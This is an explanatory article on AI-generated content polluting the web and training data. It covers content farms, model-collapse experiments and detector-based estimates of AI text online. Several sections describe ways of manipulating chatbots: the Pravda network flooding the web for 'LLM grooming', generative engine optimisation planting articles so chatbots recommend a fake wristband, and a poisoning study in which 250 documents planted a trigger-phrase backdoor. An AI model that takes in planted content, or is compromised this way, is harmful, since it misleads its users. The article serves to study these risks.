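# AI-generated content as pollution of the web and of future training data

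## What "AI pollution" of the web means, in English and in Chinese

Critics call the spread of synthetic content through the public web "AI pollution". Synthetic content is text, images or other media made wholly or largely by a generative AI model. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone has been able to produce fluent text at almost no cost, and a good deal of it has ended up on web pages. People read those pages, search engines rank them, and AI developers collect them to train new models. The critics fear for the information commons, the shared stock of public text and images that anyone can read, search or train on, such as the open web and Wikipedia. The Chinese term AI污染 translates word for word as "AI pollution", but people who use it often blame a different culprit.

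### How web text reaches readers and models

A search engine builds its index with a crawler, a program that follows links and copies the pages it finds. The engine then ranks the indexed pages whenever somebody types a query. Chatbots with a search function work similarly. The system fetches a few pages that seem relevant to the user's question, and the model uses their text to write its answer. This step, called retrieval, doesn't change the model, so a company can shut out a bad site by blocking its address. Companies differ in how well they do this. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reported that ChatGPT's answers picked up a group of sites of unknown origin aimed at key US House races, while Google's products avoided promoting them.

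Pretraining is slower and harder to undo. It is the first and largest stage of training a language model, in which the model learns to predict text from a huge corpus, much of it from the web. What the model learns is spread across billions of numerical weights, so developers can't simply delete one website's contribution afterwards. Many developers begin with Common Crawl, a public archive of repeated web snapshots, which researchers also use to measure the web. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), puts each monthly release at roughly two billion items. Developers then remove duplicates and pages that fail their quality filters, so a page can be in Common Crawl for years without any model learning from it.

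### Three claims under one word

People who speak of pollution may be making any of three claims, and the evidence for one is rarely evidence for the others.

The most familiar claim about AI pollution is that people who read and search the web now get worse material. Establishing this would take evidence that search results or chatbot answers have become less accurate or useful for the questions people actually ask, and some reason to blame synthetic content for the decline. A count of synthetic pages isn't enough, because it can include pages that nobody opens and that therefore do no harm.

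A separate claim is that future models would learn from worse data. The extreme form of this is model collapse, in which successive models degrade because they are trained on the output of earlier ones. A convincing test would compare two otherwise identical models, one trained on the current web, filtered as developers actually filter it, and the other on comparable text without the synthetic part.

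Another claim is that AI leads people to contribute less to the commons. Fewer volunteers may write on forums if people take their questions to chatbots instead, or if machine-generated replies fill the forums. Testing this claim would require records of contributions over time and a way to separate the effect of AI from declines that began before it.

These problems can occur separately. A web full of dull but accurate machine-generated text might serve readers tolerably well but still be poor training data, and a forum could lose its users even if no synthetic posts appeared on it.

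### Slop, the dead internet and old steel

Much of the English debate uses a few borrowed metaphors. One is "slop", which spread in the spring of 2024, when the programmer Simon Willison argued that unwanted AI content needed a name, as unwanted email had needed "spam". Merriam-Webster made it the word of the year for 2025. It means low-quality AI content produced in bulk and pushed at people who did not ask for it, so it covers only some synthetic content. For example, a machine translation that a reader requested is not slop.

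The "dead internet theory" is older than ChatGPT. A 2021 post on a small web forum, Agora Road's Macintosh Cafe, argued that bots and automatically generated material had replaced most human activity online some years earlier, and that governments and corporations were behind it. There is no good evidence for the conspiracy, but people still use the phrase half-seriously to describe feeds where bots seem to be talking to each other.

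Text from before 2022 has been compared to low-background steel, which was made before atmospheric nuclear tests began in 1945. The tests left radioactive particles in the air that steelmakers blew through their furnaces, so builders of sensitive radiation detectors salvaged older steel, some of it from sunken warships. In 2023 the programmer John Graham-Cumming borrowed the name for a website listing collections of text and images from before mass AI generation. *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, by Burden, Chiodo and colleagues, a group of AI researchers and legal scholars, treats access to such material as something the law might protect. The analogy is imperfect. Fallout has declined since atmospheric testing stopped, and an instrument can measure what remains in a piece of steel, whereas no detector identifies machine text with comparable certainty.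 Old text also goes out of date. The boldest uses of the image have held up poorly. Models have kept improving since Futurism's *ChatGPT Has Already Polluted the Internet* claimed that the pollution was already "kneecapping" the development of future ones.

### AI-run news sites

The best-known running count relevant to the claim about readers comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and sells the ratings. In March 2026 it listed 3,006 "AI content farms", more than double the number a year earlier, and reported growth of 300 to 500 sites a month (NewsGuard, 2026). NewsGuard counts a site if a detector made by Pangram Labs attributes a substantial portion of its content to AI, the site does not clearly disclose this, and an average reader would assume its writers are human. Analysts then check the results and remove false positives. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, the public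 tracker kept by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, gives the same total across 16 languages. It also requires strong evidence that the site operates without significant human oversight, such as chatbot error messages left in its articles.

Advertising pays for most of this. Automated systems place ads with little regard for what a site publishes, so a site that turns out dozens of articles a day can earn money from its visitors. In October 2025 a content farm called "News 24" reported that Coca-Cola had threatened to withdraw its Super Bowl sponsorship over the choice of the rapper Bad Bunny for the halftime show. Coca-Cola was not a sponsor, but the story still carried ads from Expedia, AT&T and other large brands. Another farm, "CitizenWatchReport", invented an $814,000 hotel bill in Ukraine for two US senators. Russian state media repeated the story, and large American social media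 accounts then spread it. NewsGuard's evidence covers how these falsehoods spread and the money behind them, but not how many readers believed them, which is harder to find out.

Some operators buy sites that already have an audience, which is quicker than building one. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) describes a company, Brown Brothers Media, that acquires legitimate news sites and fills them with AI text under the names of invented writers. The owners say their sites draw 50 million page views a month. If that is roughly right, a handful of purchased sites may matter more than hundreds of obscure new ones.

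NewsGuard's total is best treated as a minimum. Jordaan (2026), in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, reports that the French journalist Jean-Marc Manach has identified more than 15,000 AI news sites in French alone, five times NewsGuard's figure for all 16 languages. Fewer than 300 operators run most of them, which suggests that the site is a poor unit of measurement. Some of the growth in NewsGuard's count is also likely due to better detection. In 2023 its analysts looked for candidates by searching for phrases that chatbots commonly produce, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *The rise of AI-generated news websites*, and a modern detector will catch sites that such a search would miss. NewsGuard and Pangram also have a commercial interest in these figures, since NewsGuard sells the list to advertisers and Pangram sells the detector.

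### The Pravda network and "LLM grooming"

The Pravda network is a large group of pro-Kremlin websites that, unlike content farms, seem to make little effort to attract visitors. This led researchers to suspect that the sites were really aimed at software. VIGINUM, the French government's service for countering foreign information operations, exposed the wider operation in February 2024. The sites publish nothing original. Automated systems copy articles from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels, translate them and post them. Most of this material is not synthetic content in the strict sense, because people wrote the original propaganda.

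The American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) states the suspicion most fully. The network's sites lack a search function, are poorly formatted and scroll unreliably, and the Project inferred that somebody may have built them to flood large language models (LLMs), a tactic it called "LLM grooming". It also considered more ordinary explanations, including that the operators simply wanted to saturate the web.

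Its report is the source of the often-repeated figure of 3.6 million articles a year. Researchers sampled ten of the network's 97 sites for 48 hours each in January and February 2025, found a mean of 213.4 articles per site, and extrapolated from that. The estimate is fragile because the Serbian-language site alone supplied 1,112 of the 2,134 articles. But the sample missed the site aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, so the Project thinks the figure is too low. Later writers presented this projection as a count of articles published in 2024. The order of magnitude is still probably right. *Link by link* (2025), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), reports that the network had published more than six million articles by November 2025. ISD also found hundreds of web pages linking to Pravda articles, and more than 80 percent of the pages it reviewed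 treated the articles as credible.

Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported NewsGuard's finding that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false stories 33 percent of the time. The audit used 15 false stories that the network had carried. According to The Decoder's breakdown, the chatbots repeated the falsehood in 33.5 percent of answers, debunked it in 48.2 percent and gave no clear verdict in 18.2 percent.

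*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, reported a very different figure. In April 2025, researchers put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 from Manchester and Bern, running each prompt four times per chatbot in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 percent) supported the false claim and 34 (8 percent) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers cited a Pravda site to support a falsehood. The study criticizes NewsGuard for withholding its full prompts and coding scheme, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

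Harder questions cannot account for the whole gap. Five of the 13 prompts came from NewsGuard's own report, and they produced 160 of the 416 answers. Even if all 21 bad answers were among those 160, the rate would be 13 percent, well below a third. The two audits also used different sets of chatbots and different coding rules, and an outsider cannot say how much each difference contributed without NewsGuard's full materials. The lower figure is better documented. Neither figure estimates the rate in ordinary use, because both teams started from claims they knew the network had spread.

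The Harvard study attributes the failures it did find to "data voids", topics on which reputable sources have published little. All 34 citations came from narrow prompts (14 from NewsGuard's set and 20 from prompts written to match obscure Pravda stories), and none from the widely debunked claims. This is good evidence that the danger lies in neglected topics, but it is a weaker argument against grooming than it looks, because an operation that posts millions of articles will often be the only publisher on an obscure subject. The study also concedes that people can create voids on purpose.

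All of this concerns answers from chatbots connected to search. It is less clear whether models have also absorbed the network's articles in training. DFRLab found that Common Crawl held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later, still a tiny fraction of the archive. It could not test whether a model had learned from them, because the large open model available to it, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, has a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, before most Pravda content existed. Instead, it gave the model the openings of older propaganda articles to see whether it would complete them. The model reproduced almost word for word an article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, published by the Russian state outlet RT and archived by Common Crawl at least 17 times. It reproduced nothing from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation,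 although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. DFRLab's conclusion that training data "has already been compromised" therefore holds for some state propaganda but remains unproven for Pravda.

DFRLab responds to the point about small fractions by arguing that a small number of documents can be enough. It cites an October 2025 experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which 250 malicious documents compromised models with 13 billion parameters. But those documents trained the models to produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase, which is much simpler than training them to express a particular view of the war in Ukraine. Research on ordinary state media provides better evidence that the training route matters. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found across six studies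 that government control of the press already affects what models write, through their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports filtering the Pravda sites out of its corpus, along with other domains under EU sanctions.

### AI污染 and the Chinese discussion

The Chinese compound AI污染 has no preposition, so it can mean pollution by AI or pollution of AI. English writers nearly always mean pollution by AI. In China, officials and state media have largely been concerned with pollution of AI, in which bad data gets into AI systems that people have come to rely on. Platform users use a related term, AI垃圾 ("AI garbage"), in everyday complaints, and it is close in meaning to "slop". 语料污染 means pollution of a training corpus, and 数据投毒 or AI投毒 ("poisoning") implies that the pollution was deliberate.

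Poisoning came to wide public attention on March 15, 2026, when the state broadcaster CCTV targeted generative engine optimisation (生成式引擎优化, or GEO) in its annual consumer-rights programme, the 315 Gala. GEO is the business of arranging web content so that chatbots mention a client's product, much as search engine optimisation tries to raise a client's site in search rankings. The technology outlet 数据猿 explains how this works in *解决AI数据“投毒”问题,刻不容缓*. A merchant pays a GEO firm, the firm spreads promotional articles full of chosen keywords across the web, and a chatbot searching for sources finds them and recommends the merchant.

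For the programme, undercover reporters carried out the whole process with a fictitious product, a smart wristband called Apollo-9. Several AI systems recommended it within days of promotional articles going online, according to GMT Eight's *In‑Depth Analysis Of The “GEO Chaos” Exposed On 315* (2026). The day after the broadcast, a creator on the video platform Bilibili got the same result with a different invented product, so the weakness was not limited to one vendor or one set of articles. Chatbots later began to identify Apollo-9 as the fake from the programme, apparently because news coverage by then far outnumbered the planted articles. This is consistent with the data-void explanation, since nobody else had written about the wristband before CCTV did.

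Apollo-9 is an incomplete case of AI pollution in the English sense. It documents how a false page led to a chatbot's recommendation. But Finet, a Hong Kong financial news service, describes promotional articles that people posted in bulk by hand, and this does not establish that a model wrote them. Whether a person or a model wrote the page makes no difference to a chatbot that retrieves it, but AI makes such articles cheaper to produce in large numbers.

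Accounts differ on who is to blame. Lv reports in *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks* that CCTV accused GEO firms of mass-producing false information to interfere with how models gather material. The Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, had already made pollution a matter of national security. *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says* (Zou, 2025) summarises an August 2025 article in which the ministry warned of training data that mixed false information, fabricated narratives and biased viewpoints. After the CCTV show, according to 数据猿, the ministry accused hostile forces abroad of using GEO to spread rumours through chatbots. In this official usage, "pollution" covers false content and also politically unwelcome content, which may not be false.

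Researchers have used the word "pollution" for spam that people put on the Chinese web well before generative AI. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, examines the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT models, the list of text fragments (tokens) from which the models build sentences. Many of the Chinese entries are phrases from pornography and online gambling. Fragments are generally included in such a list because they are frequent in the text used to create it, so the presence of these phrases suggests that spam made up a noticeable share of the Chinese text.

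Li, Feng and Huang (2025) argue in *Breaking through “data bottleneck” of AI large models*, published in the bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, that Chinese corpora fall short in both quantity and quality, and they want a national platform to supply better ones. In *人工智能就绪的公共语料库*, 郑 and 杨 (2026) of Fudan University make the case for public corpora as a kind of infrastructure. If good text is scarce, a given quantity of bad text makes up more of a model's training data. DFRLab expects the same effect in languages other than English generally. Concern about pollution thus supports a policy of building clean collections, alongside China's rules on labelling AI content.

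Few published Chinese sources seem to question the alarm, and those that do mostly object to its breadth. Finet's article defends the GEO trade by distinguishing firms that inject lies from firms that give chatbots accurate and consistent information about real products, which it calls entirely reasonable. The defence is self-interested but has some merit, since a company that corrects a chatbot's error about its own goods is not polluting the web. The Fudan legal scholar Ge (2026), who has no product to sell, reaches a similar position in *On the Economic Law Regulation of Generative Engine Optimization*. Ge sorts GEO into four types, judges each by its truthfulness, transparency, legitimacy and proportionality, and holds that existing law on advertising and unfair competition can deal with the abuses. *Data Pollination*, by Xie, Pei and colleagues, drops the pollution metaphor altogether.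 It treats the circulation of model outputs through platforms and training corpora as an evolutionary process among models, and treats the long-term direction of that process as a research question.

Apollo-9 and the Coca-Cola story show that the harm can happen and roughly how, but not how often, because reporters and auditors start from a falsehood they already know and look for where it appears. Measuring the rate requires a random sample of pages, searches or chatbot answers, chosen before anyone knows what is in them.

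## Theory and experiments on training models with AI output

The fear that synthetic content will spoil future models comes largely from laboratory experiments in which researchers train a model, generate a dataset with it, train a second model on that dataset, and continue for several generations. The best-known study of this kind is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*. It divides the resulting degradation, called model collapse, into an early and a late stage. In early collapse, a model loses information about the tails of the distribution, which contain rare items such as unusual facts, styles or languages. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

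### How repeated sampling loses the tails

Three kinds of error build up from one generation of models to the next. The main one is sampling error, which occurs because a finite dataset never represents its source perfectly, and it is enough to cause collapse on its own. The model may also be too simple for the data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to measurements that form two humps. Finally, the training procedure may fail to find the best version of the model even with unlimited data.

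Suppose that one sentence in a thousand mentions a certain rare disease. A random sample of 1,000 sentences has a 37 percent chance of containing no mention of it. If that happens, a model that simply reproduces the frequencies in the sample will never mention the disease, and neither will any later model if each learns only from the output of the one before. Common items can disappear in the same way, but this usually takes far longer. Shumailov and colleagues show that in this simple setting the process always ends with a model that produces only one item.

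The same thing happens to a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution). Start with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, draw 100 numbers, estimate the mean and variance from them, draw 100 new numbers from the fitted curve, and repeat. Each refit multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages exactly 1, so no single refit is biased. But the factors compound, so the typical variance after many generations depends on the average of their logarithms, which is about −0.0101. After 100 generations, the typical variance is e^(−1.01), or about 36 percent of the original. If the mean has not moved, values more than two of the original standard deviations from it have gone from about one draw in 22 to one in 1,100.

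About two thirds of individual runs end with a variance between 9 and 150 percent of the original, while the average over all runs stays at the original value because a few become very wide. Shumailov and colleagues prove that, for any fixed sample size, the variance shrinks to zero in the long run with probability 1. Larger samples slow this down. With 10,000 numbers per generation, the fall to 36 percent would take about 10,000 generations. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats the process as a random walk and studies how fast the samples must grow from one generation to the next to prevent collapse. They must grow even faster if the estimates are biased.

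### The language and image experiments

The language experiment in the *Nature* paper was small. The team took OPT-125m, an open model from Meta with 125 million parameters (adjustable weights), and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on wikitext2, a set of Wikipedia articles. The model then continued every 64-token passage in the training set with 64 tokens of its own, which produced a synthetic dataset of the same size for the next model. The team continued this for nine generations of synthetic data and repeated the experiment five times. They scored each model by its perplexity on real Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly the model predicts that text.

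Fine-tuning OPT-125m on real Wikipedia articles reduced its perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, from 115 to 34. Later generations trained only on model output had perplexities 20 to 28 points higher. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Even with a perplexity of about 60, the models still predicted Wikipedia text much better than OPT-125m had before fine-tuning. When every round of training included a random 10 percent of the original data, perplexity rose only slightly.

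The team generated text with beam search, which probably made the damage worse. Beam search looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing one at random, so unlikely text becomes rarer in every round.

Alemohammad and colleagues reported a related result for images in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2023; MAD is short for "model autophagy disorder"). In one experiment, they repeatedly trained an image generator, StyleGAN2, on both photographs and synthetic images of faces. According to *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), the image error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off.

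### Replacing data and accumulating it

In the OPT experiment, each generation's synthetic data replaced most or all of the earlier data, whereas old web pages mostly stay available when new ones appear. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, therefore compared replacing the earlier data with adding each generation's output to it. They pretrained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The models' error on test stories rose from generation to generation when the data was replaced, but stayed level or fell when it accumulated. Models that generate molecular structures showed much the same pattern.

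A linear model explains the difference. The first generation estimates a straight-line relationship from noisy real examples. It then produces new answers for the same inputs, with fresh noise added, and the next generation learns from those. If E is the error of the first generation, the error after n generations is:

- nE when data are replaced
- E(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) when data accumulate

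When each generation's data replaces the last, every generation adds its full share of noise to the noise it inherited. When data accumulates, the batch added in generation i makes up only 1/i of the total, so its noise moves the estimate by 1/i as much and adds only 1/i² as much to the squared error. After ten generations, the squared error is 10 times the first generation's under replacement and about 1.55 times under accumulation. Under accumulation, it can never exceed π²/6 (about 1.645) times the first generation's, even though the share of real data shrinks towards zero.

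Keeping the older material matters, beyond the extra data it provides. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered a dataset that grows just as fast but comes entirely from the latest model. The error of models trained this way still rises without limit, though only logarithmically.

The language models in these experiments had only 9 million to 125 million parameters. They trained on TinyStories, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote, so even the "real" data was synthetic. The stories are at a kindergarten reading level and have fewer rare words and facts to lose than the web does. In the experiments on images of faces, error still rose slowly as data accumulated, and the generated faces lost minor details such as glasses. Accumulation also requires each generation to train on more data than the last. Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse or Thrive*, let data accumulate but trained each generation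 on a fixed-size subset, and found that the models degraded slowly.

### Can one synthetic example in a thousand do harm?

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2025) is more pessimistic, reporting that a synthetic share as small as one in 1,000 can stop larger training sets from improving a model. (The abstract of an October 2024 version gave the figure as 1 percent.) The proof covers linear regression and a simplified stand-in for neural networks. It assumes that the synthetic share stays constant as the dataset grows, and that synthetic data differ from real data by an amount that doesn't shrink.

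Under those assumptions, a very large dataset leaves an extra error of roughly p²c², where p is the synthetic share and c² is the average squared gap between the real and synthetic answers to the same question. More data of the same mixture cannot remove this error, but it can be tiny. At a synthetic share of one in 1,000, it is a millionth of c², and a developer would notice it only after reducing every other source of error to a similar level. At 10 percent, it is a hundredth of c², which could matter. The one-in-1,000 figure is therefore correct as a statement about the limit, but it is easy to misread as a claim that a trace of AI text ruins a model. Dohmatob and colleagues also report supporting experiments with GPT-2 models, again on machine-written children's stories.

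This conflicts less with the accumulation result than it seems to. In the linear model of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, the synthetic answers come from a model fitted to real data, so they get closer to the truth as the dataset grows. Dohmatob and colleagues instead assume a fixed gap between synthetic and real data. On the web, part of that gap probably shrinks and part of it persists. Better models make fewer factual mistakes, but companies also tune chatbots to write in a particular style, which more training data won't necessarily bring closer to ordinary human writing.

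Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. Several concern error on real data, and they differ on whether it must only rise, rise catastrophically or grow without limit. Others concern the output, which may lose variety, lose its tails or contain things that no real source would produce. Another is a change in the scaling law, the relationship between the amount of training data and a model's error. A model can therefore have bounded error and still lose scaling, if its error settles at a level that further data doesn't lower. In the MAD paper, the face experiment counted as collapse because the error rose, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues held that the same experiment avoided collapse because the error levelled off.

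Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic or unlimited rise in average error under realistic conditions, but they do expect some loss of the tails, and they don't know how much. Schaeffer also helped write the accumulation study, so this is not an independent assessment of accumulation. Their argument about how long collapse would take is fairly convincing. In the simple case where a model reproduces the frequencies in its sample, the expected number of generations before only one item survives is proportional to the size of the dataset multiplied by its entropy, a measure of its variety. For a dataset the size of the web, that means trillions of generations. This is less reassuring about the tails, because an item that appears only a few times can vanish in the first generation.

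### When collapse occurs

Keeping the original data doesn't always prevent collapse. *When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) proves that, under standard statistical assumptions, adding each generation's output to the existing data keeps models close to the truth even as the share of real data approaches zero. The number of samples per generation needs to increase only very slowly with the number of generations. But the paper also constructs cases that break these assumptions, where the first model is excellent and the second may already be poor, even though all the original data is still in the training set. These cases are artificial, and Barzilai and Shamir think that neural networks mostly meet the assumptions, at least approximately.

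Most of this work follows a single model that learns from its own output, whereas the web contains the output of many models. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent the models as a network, with an arrow from one model to another if the second trains on the first's output. Error stays under control if every model's data can be traced back, directly or through other models, to a stable source such as human text. A model that learns only from itself collapses, and so does a model that keeps training on its output, even if it also has good sources.

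Using several models may also slow the decline. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided wikitext2 among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model, pooled the copies' output and redistributed it for ten rounds. The single model did best over the first two or three rounds, but the group of four had the lowest average perplexity over all ten. Larger models and datasets made collapse worse in the least diverse groups. Diversity may not fully explain the benefit of using more models, because each of 16 models gets a sixteenth of the text and so fewer training steps per round, which could also slow its drift.

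Languages with little text online may be the most exposed. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*, argue that generated text can more easily swamp a small body of real writing, and that these languages and their dialects are often already in the tails of multilingual datasets. Their communities also have less money to collect more human text. In the bell-curve example, too, smaller samples lose variety faster. This position paper rests mainly on theory and on studies of other settings, and the size of the effect in any particular language remains uncertain.

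### Synthetic text on purpose

Developers have begun to deliberately pretrain on large amounts of synthetic text, because good web text is limited and much of what exists is badly organised. They often have a model rephrase existing pages, for example as an encyclopedia entry, a table or a set of questions and answers. The information still comes from the original page, and the model mainly changes its form.

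In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters to test whether synthetic text helps in pre-training. With large amounts of data, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same prediction error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training only on rephrased text was no faster than training on web text. Training only on newly generated "textbooks" was clearly worse, and mixtures containing them showed some of the patterns that collapse theory predicts. The experiment covered only one generation of models, so it did not test what happens when their output becomes training data for the next.

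Researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, obtained similar results in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026). Their models trained on a mixture of web text and pages rewritten as tables averaged 17.18 on 12 benchmarks, against 13.77 for those trained on the best ordinary web corpus they tried. Mixing again beat synthetic text alone, although the difference was negligible for pages rewritten as maths problems. The best synthetic share was 60 to 80 percent, compared with about 30 percent in Kang and colleagues' study. The two teams used different source text, prompts and measures of success, so there is probably no single correct ratio.

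Variety in the rewritten text mattered more than neatness. The generator Qwen 3 followed its instructions perfectly in a sample of 1,000 maths rewrites, but 115 of them began with identical text. SmolLM2 gave complete solutions in only 68 percent of its sample, yet models trained with its text performed better. Models trained with the rewritten text did worse than those trained on the best web corpus on two tests of everyday reasoning, HellaSwag and PIQA, a difference that the average score hides.

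Deliberate use of synthetic text differs from unfiltered scraping mainly in how much the developer controls. The developer picks the source pages, the generator and the synthetic share, and can test the recipe on small models first. A crawler collects unknown proportions of text that strangers generated for their own purposes, sometimes only for advertising revenue. Checking synthetic text against the truth also helps, and Barzilai and Shamir cite several studies in which even minimal feedback of this kind substantially reduces the risk of collapse. But the SmolLM2 result suggests that developers can get good training data without checking every page, as long as they test the recipe as a whole.

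### ChatGPT's traces in Common Crawl

There is less evidence about the synthetic text that developers scrape by accident. In 2024, Hugging Face's *FineWeb* described how the company built an open corpus of 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. The team trained two models of 1.8 billion parameters on each snapshot, and the most recent snapshots gave strong results. To see whether synthetic text might be partly responsible, the team counted seven words and phrases that ChatGPT commonly uses, including "delve" and "rich tapestry". The frequency of these terms stayed roughly constant until early 2023 and then rose steeply.

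The team concluded that synthetic text did not seem to do drastic harm and might even help, but that this might not hold for much larger training runs. This is somewhat reassuring, but it falls well short of a controlled test. Snapshots differ in many ways, and the team could not explain why some performed far worse than others. They also didn't train a matching model without the synthetic pages, and that model might have performed even better.

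Removing those pages would have been difficult. Hugging Face counted phrases because it knew of no foolproof way to detect AI text, and detectors still make mistakes. Ordinary quality filters aren't designed to detect it. For a smaller corpus, FineWeb-Edu, the team asked Meta's Llama 3 to rate pages for educational value, trained a classifier on the ratings, and discarded 92 percent of the text. A filter like this probably removes a lot of slop, but it isn't designed to reject a tidy explanation written by a chatbot and may well favour one. Jarvis and colleagues also warn that filters for AI text may delete authentic but unusual language and leave fluent synthetic text in place, which would damage the tails they were supposed to protect.

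Developers can exclude domains they already know are bad, as the TildeOpen team did with the Pravda sites. Watermarks would help identify text from generators that apply them. Developers can also use crawls from before ChatGPT. Shumailov and colleagues expect access to such text to favour companies that started early, but Common Crawl's old snapshots are public, so the advantage may be small for ordinary web pages.

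## Measurements of how much of the web is AI-written, and its effects

To estimate how much of the web is AI-written, researchers run a detector on a large sample of pages. Four such studies published in 2026 produced estimates ranging from 10 to 50 percent. The estimates differ mainly because the studies counted different things, but also because of detector errors.

### How a detector's errors distort a count

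A detector's sensitivity is the share of AI-written pages that it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of human-written pages that it wrongly flags. Prevalence is the true share of pages that contain AI-written text, which usually differs from the share flagged. If both error rates are known, prevalence follows from the flags:

prevalence = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

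Suppose a detector flags 20 percent of pages, catches 80 percent of AI pages and wrongly flags 1 percent of human ones. The actual share of AI pages is then (0.20 − 0.01)/(0.80 − 0.01), or about 24 percent. The flagged share is too low because the detector misses more AI pages than it wrongly flags human ones. When AI text is rare, the flagged share can be too high, and most flagged pages can be human-written.

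Error rates measured on test sets often don't hold on the live web. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) set Open Pangram, a free detector from Pangram Labs, to flag 1 percent of the human writing in an English test set. Among web pages archived before 2022, when there was almost no AI text, it flagged 4.5 percent of those in English only and 28.5 percent of those that mixed English with another language. The false alarms clustered on particular sites, so page templates may have caused them. A false-positive rate of 4.5 percent instead of 1 percent would lower the estimate in the example from 24 to about 21 percent.

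The correction works for a whole sample but can't identify which pages the detector got wrong, so the detector is unsafe for judging one writer. If 10,000 people enter a writing competition and 100 of them used AI, the detector in the example would correctly flag 80 of the 100 and wrongly flag 99 others. A detector with a low average rate of false flags can also have a high rate for a particular group. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61 percent of 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers, but very few essays by American schoolchildren. Many detectors look for predictable text, and people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary. Newer detectors may do better, but people still use them to support accusations. In October 2026, as Visokay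 and colleagues recount, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI.

### Four estimates

Visokay and colleagues drew 5.1 million pages in all languages from Common Crawl and corrected for detector errors. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used only English pages from the same archive and reported the share flagged as AI-written. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled websites newly added to the Internet Archive. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026) covers only articles and comes from Graphite, a search-marketing firm with a commercial interest in how AI articles perform.

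| Study | Sample | Unit | Detector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million pages, all languages, 2019–2026 | Page with at least 500 characters of main text | Open Pangram, plus Binoculars for English; corrected | About 24% in August 2026 |
| Bestvater and colleagues (Pew) | 490,000 English pages, 2021–2026 | Any page | Open Pangram; uncorrected | 10% in July 2026; 35% of dated pages published since ChatGPT |
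| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, August 2022 to May 2025 | One page per website | Pangram v3; uncorrected | 35% by mid-2025 |
| Graphite | 55,400 English articles, 2020 to March 2026 | Article or list of at least 100 words | Average of Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks | About 50% of new articles, flat since early 2025 |

Much of the gap arises because some estimates cover all pages and others only new ones. Many pages predate ChatGPT, which lowers the AI-written share of the web as a whole. Pew's two figures come from the same July 2026 sample, but the 35 percent covers only pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. It is also the less reliable figure. According to Pew Research Center, only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a date in their code, so the figure rests on 1,500 pages at most, and pages with dates aren't a random subset. Dolezal and colleagues also report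 35 percent, but the match is partly a coincidence, since Pew's figure covers pages published over nearly four years and theirs covers new sites in a single month of 2025.

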